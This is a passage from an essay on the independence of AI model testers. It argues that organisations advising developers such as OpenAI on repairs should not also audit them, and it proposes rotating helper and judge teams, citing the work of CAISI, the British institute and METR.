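Goodfire's role combines assessment with helping OpenAI debug its models and improve their alignment. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that a workshop of 22 experts produced a rule against such combinations, under which the same organisation should not provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. The workshop was mainly about estimating the risks of AI, and Jackson and colleagues defend the rule only briefly because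 they treat it as an obvious caveat.

Kalkar and colleagues would forbid AI testers to sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. Financial auditors have worked under a similar rule since the Enron scandal.

Supporters of hands-on help argue that testers become competent by working closely with developers. Early access to ChatGPT Agent did help CAISI's team understand the system before attacking the released version, and a team without that access might have stopped at the two flaws that looked harmless. But the team learned by examining the system and trying to break it, which it could have done without advising OpenAI on repairs. Giving advice probably also teaches testers things like why an obvious fix fails, but this benefit is smaller than supporters tend to suggest, and testers can get part of it by retesting the repaired product.

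When a company needs help, one team could give it and another could judge the result. Suppose three companies need safeguards against biological misuse, and four teams know how to test them. Each company could have one team help with repairs and a different one run the final test, and the teams could swap companies the next year. The helpers could give the judges their notes on how the system works but keep back their list of attacks, so the judges would have to think of their own.

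The American and British institutes could divide the work in the same way, with one helping to repair a model's safeguards and the other testing the result. But Britain's loss of access in September 2026 suggests that either government might be left without a model to test.

For the most secret tests, a country may have only one team with both the skills and the security clearances, and that team will have to both help developers and judge their work. It could still publish enough for readers to distinguish its help from its judgment. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating research. It published its original opinion, a second opinion that took account of changes Anthropic was making to the report, and an appendix on the differences between the two.
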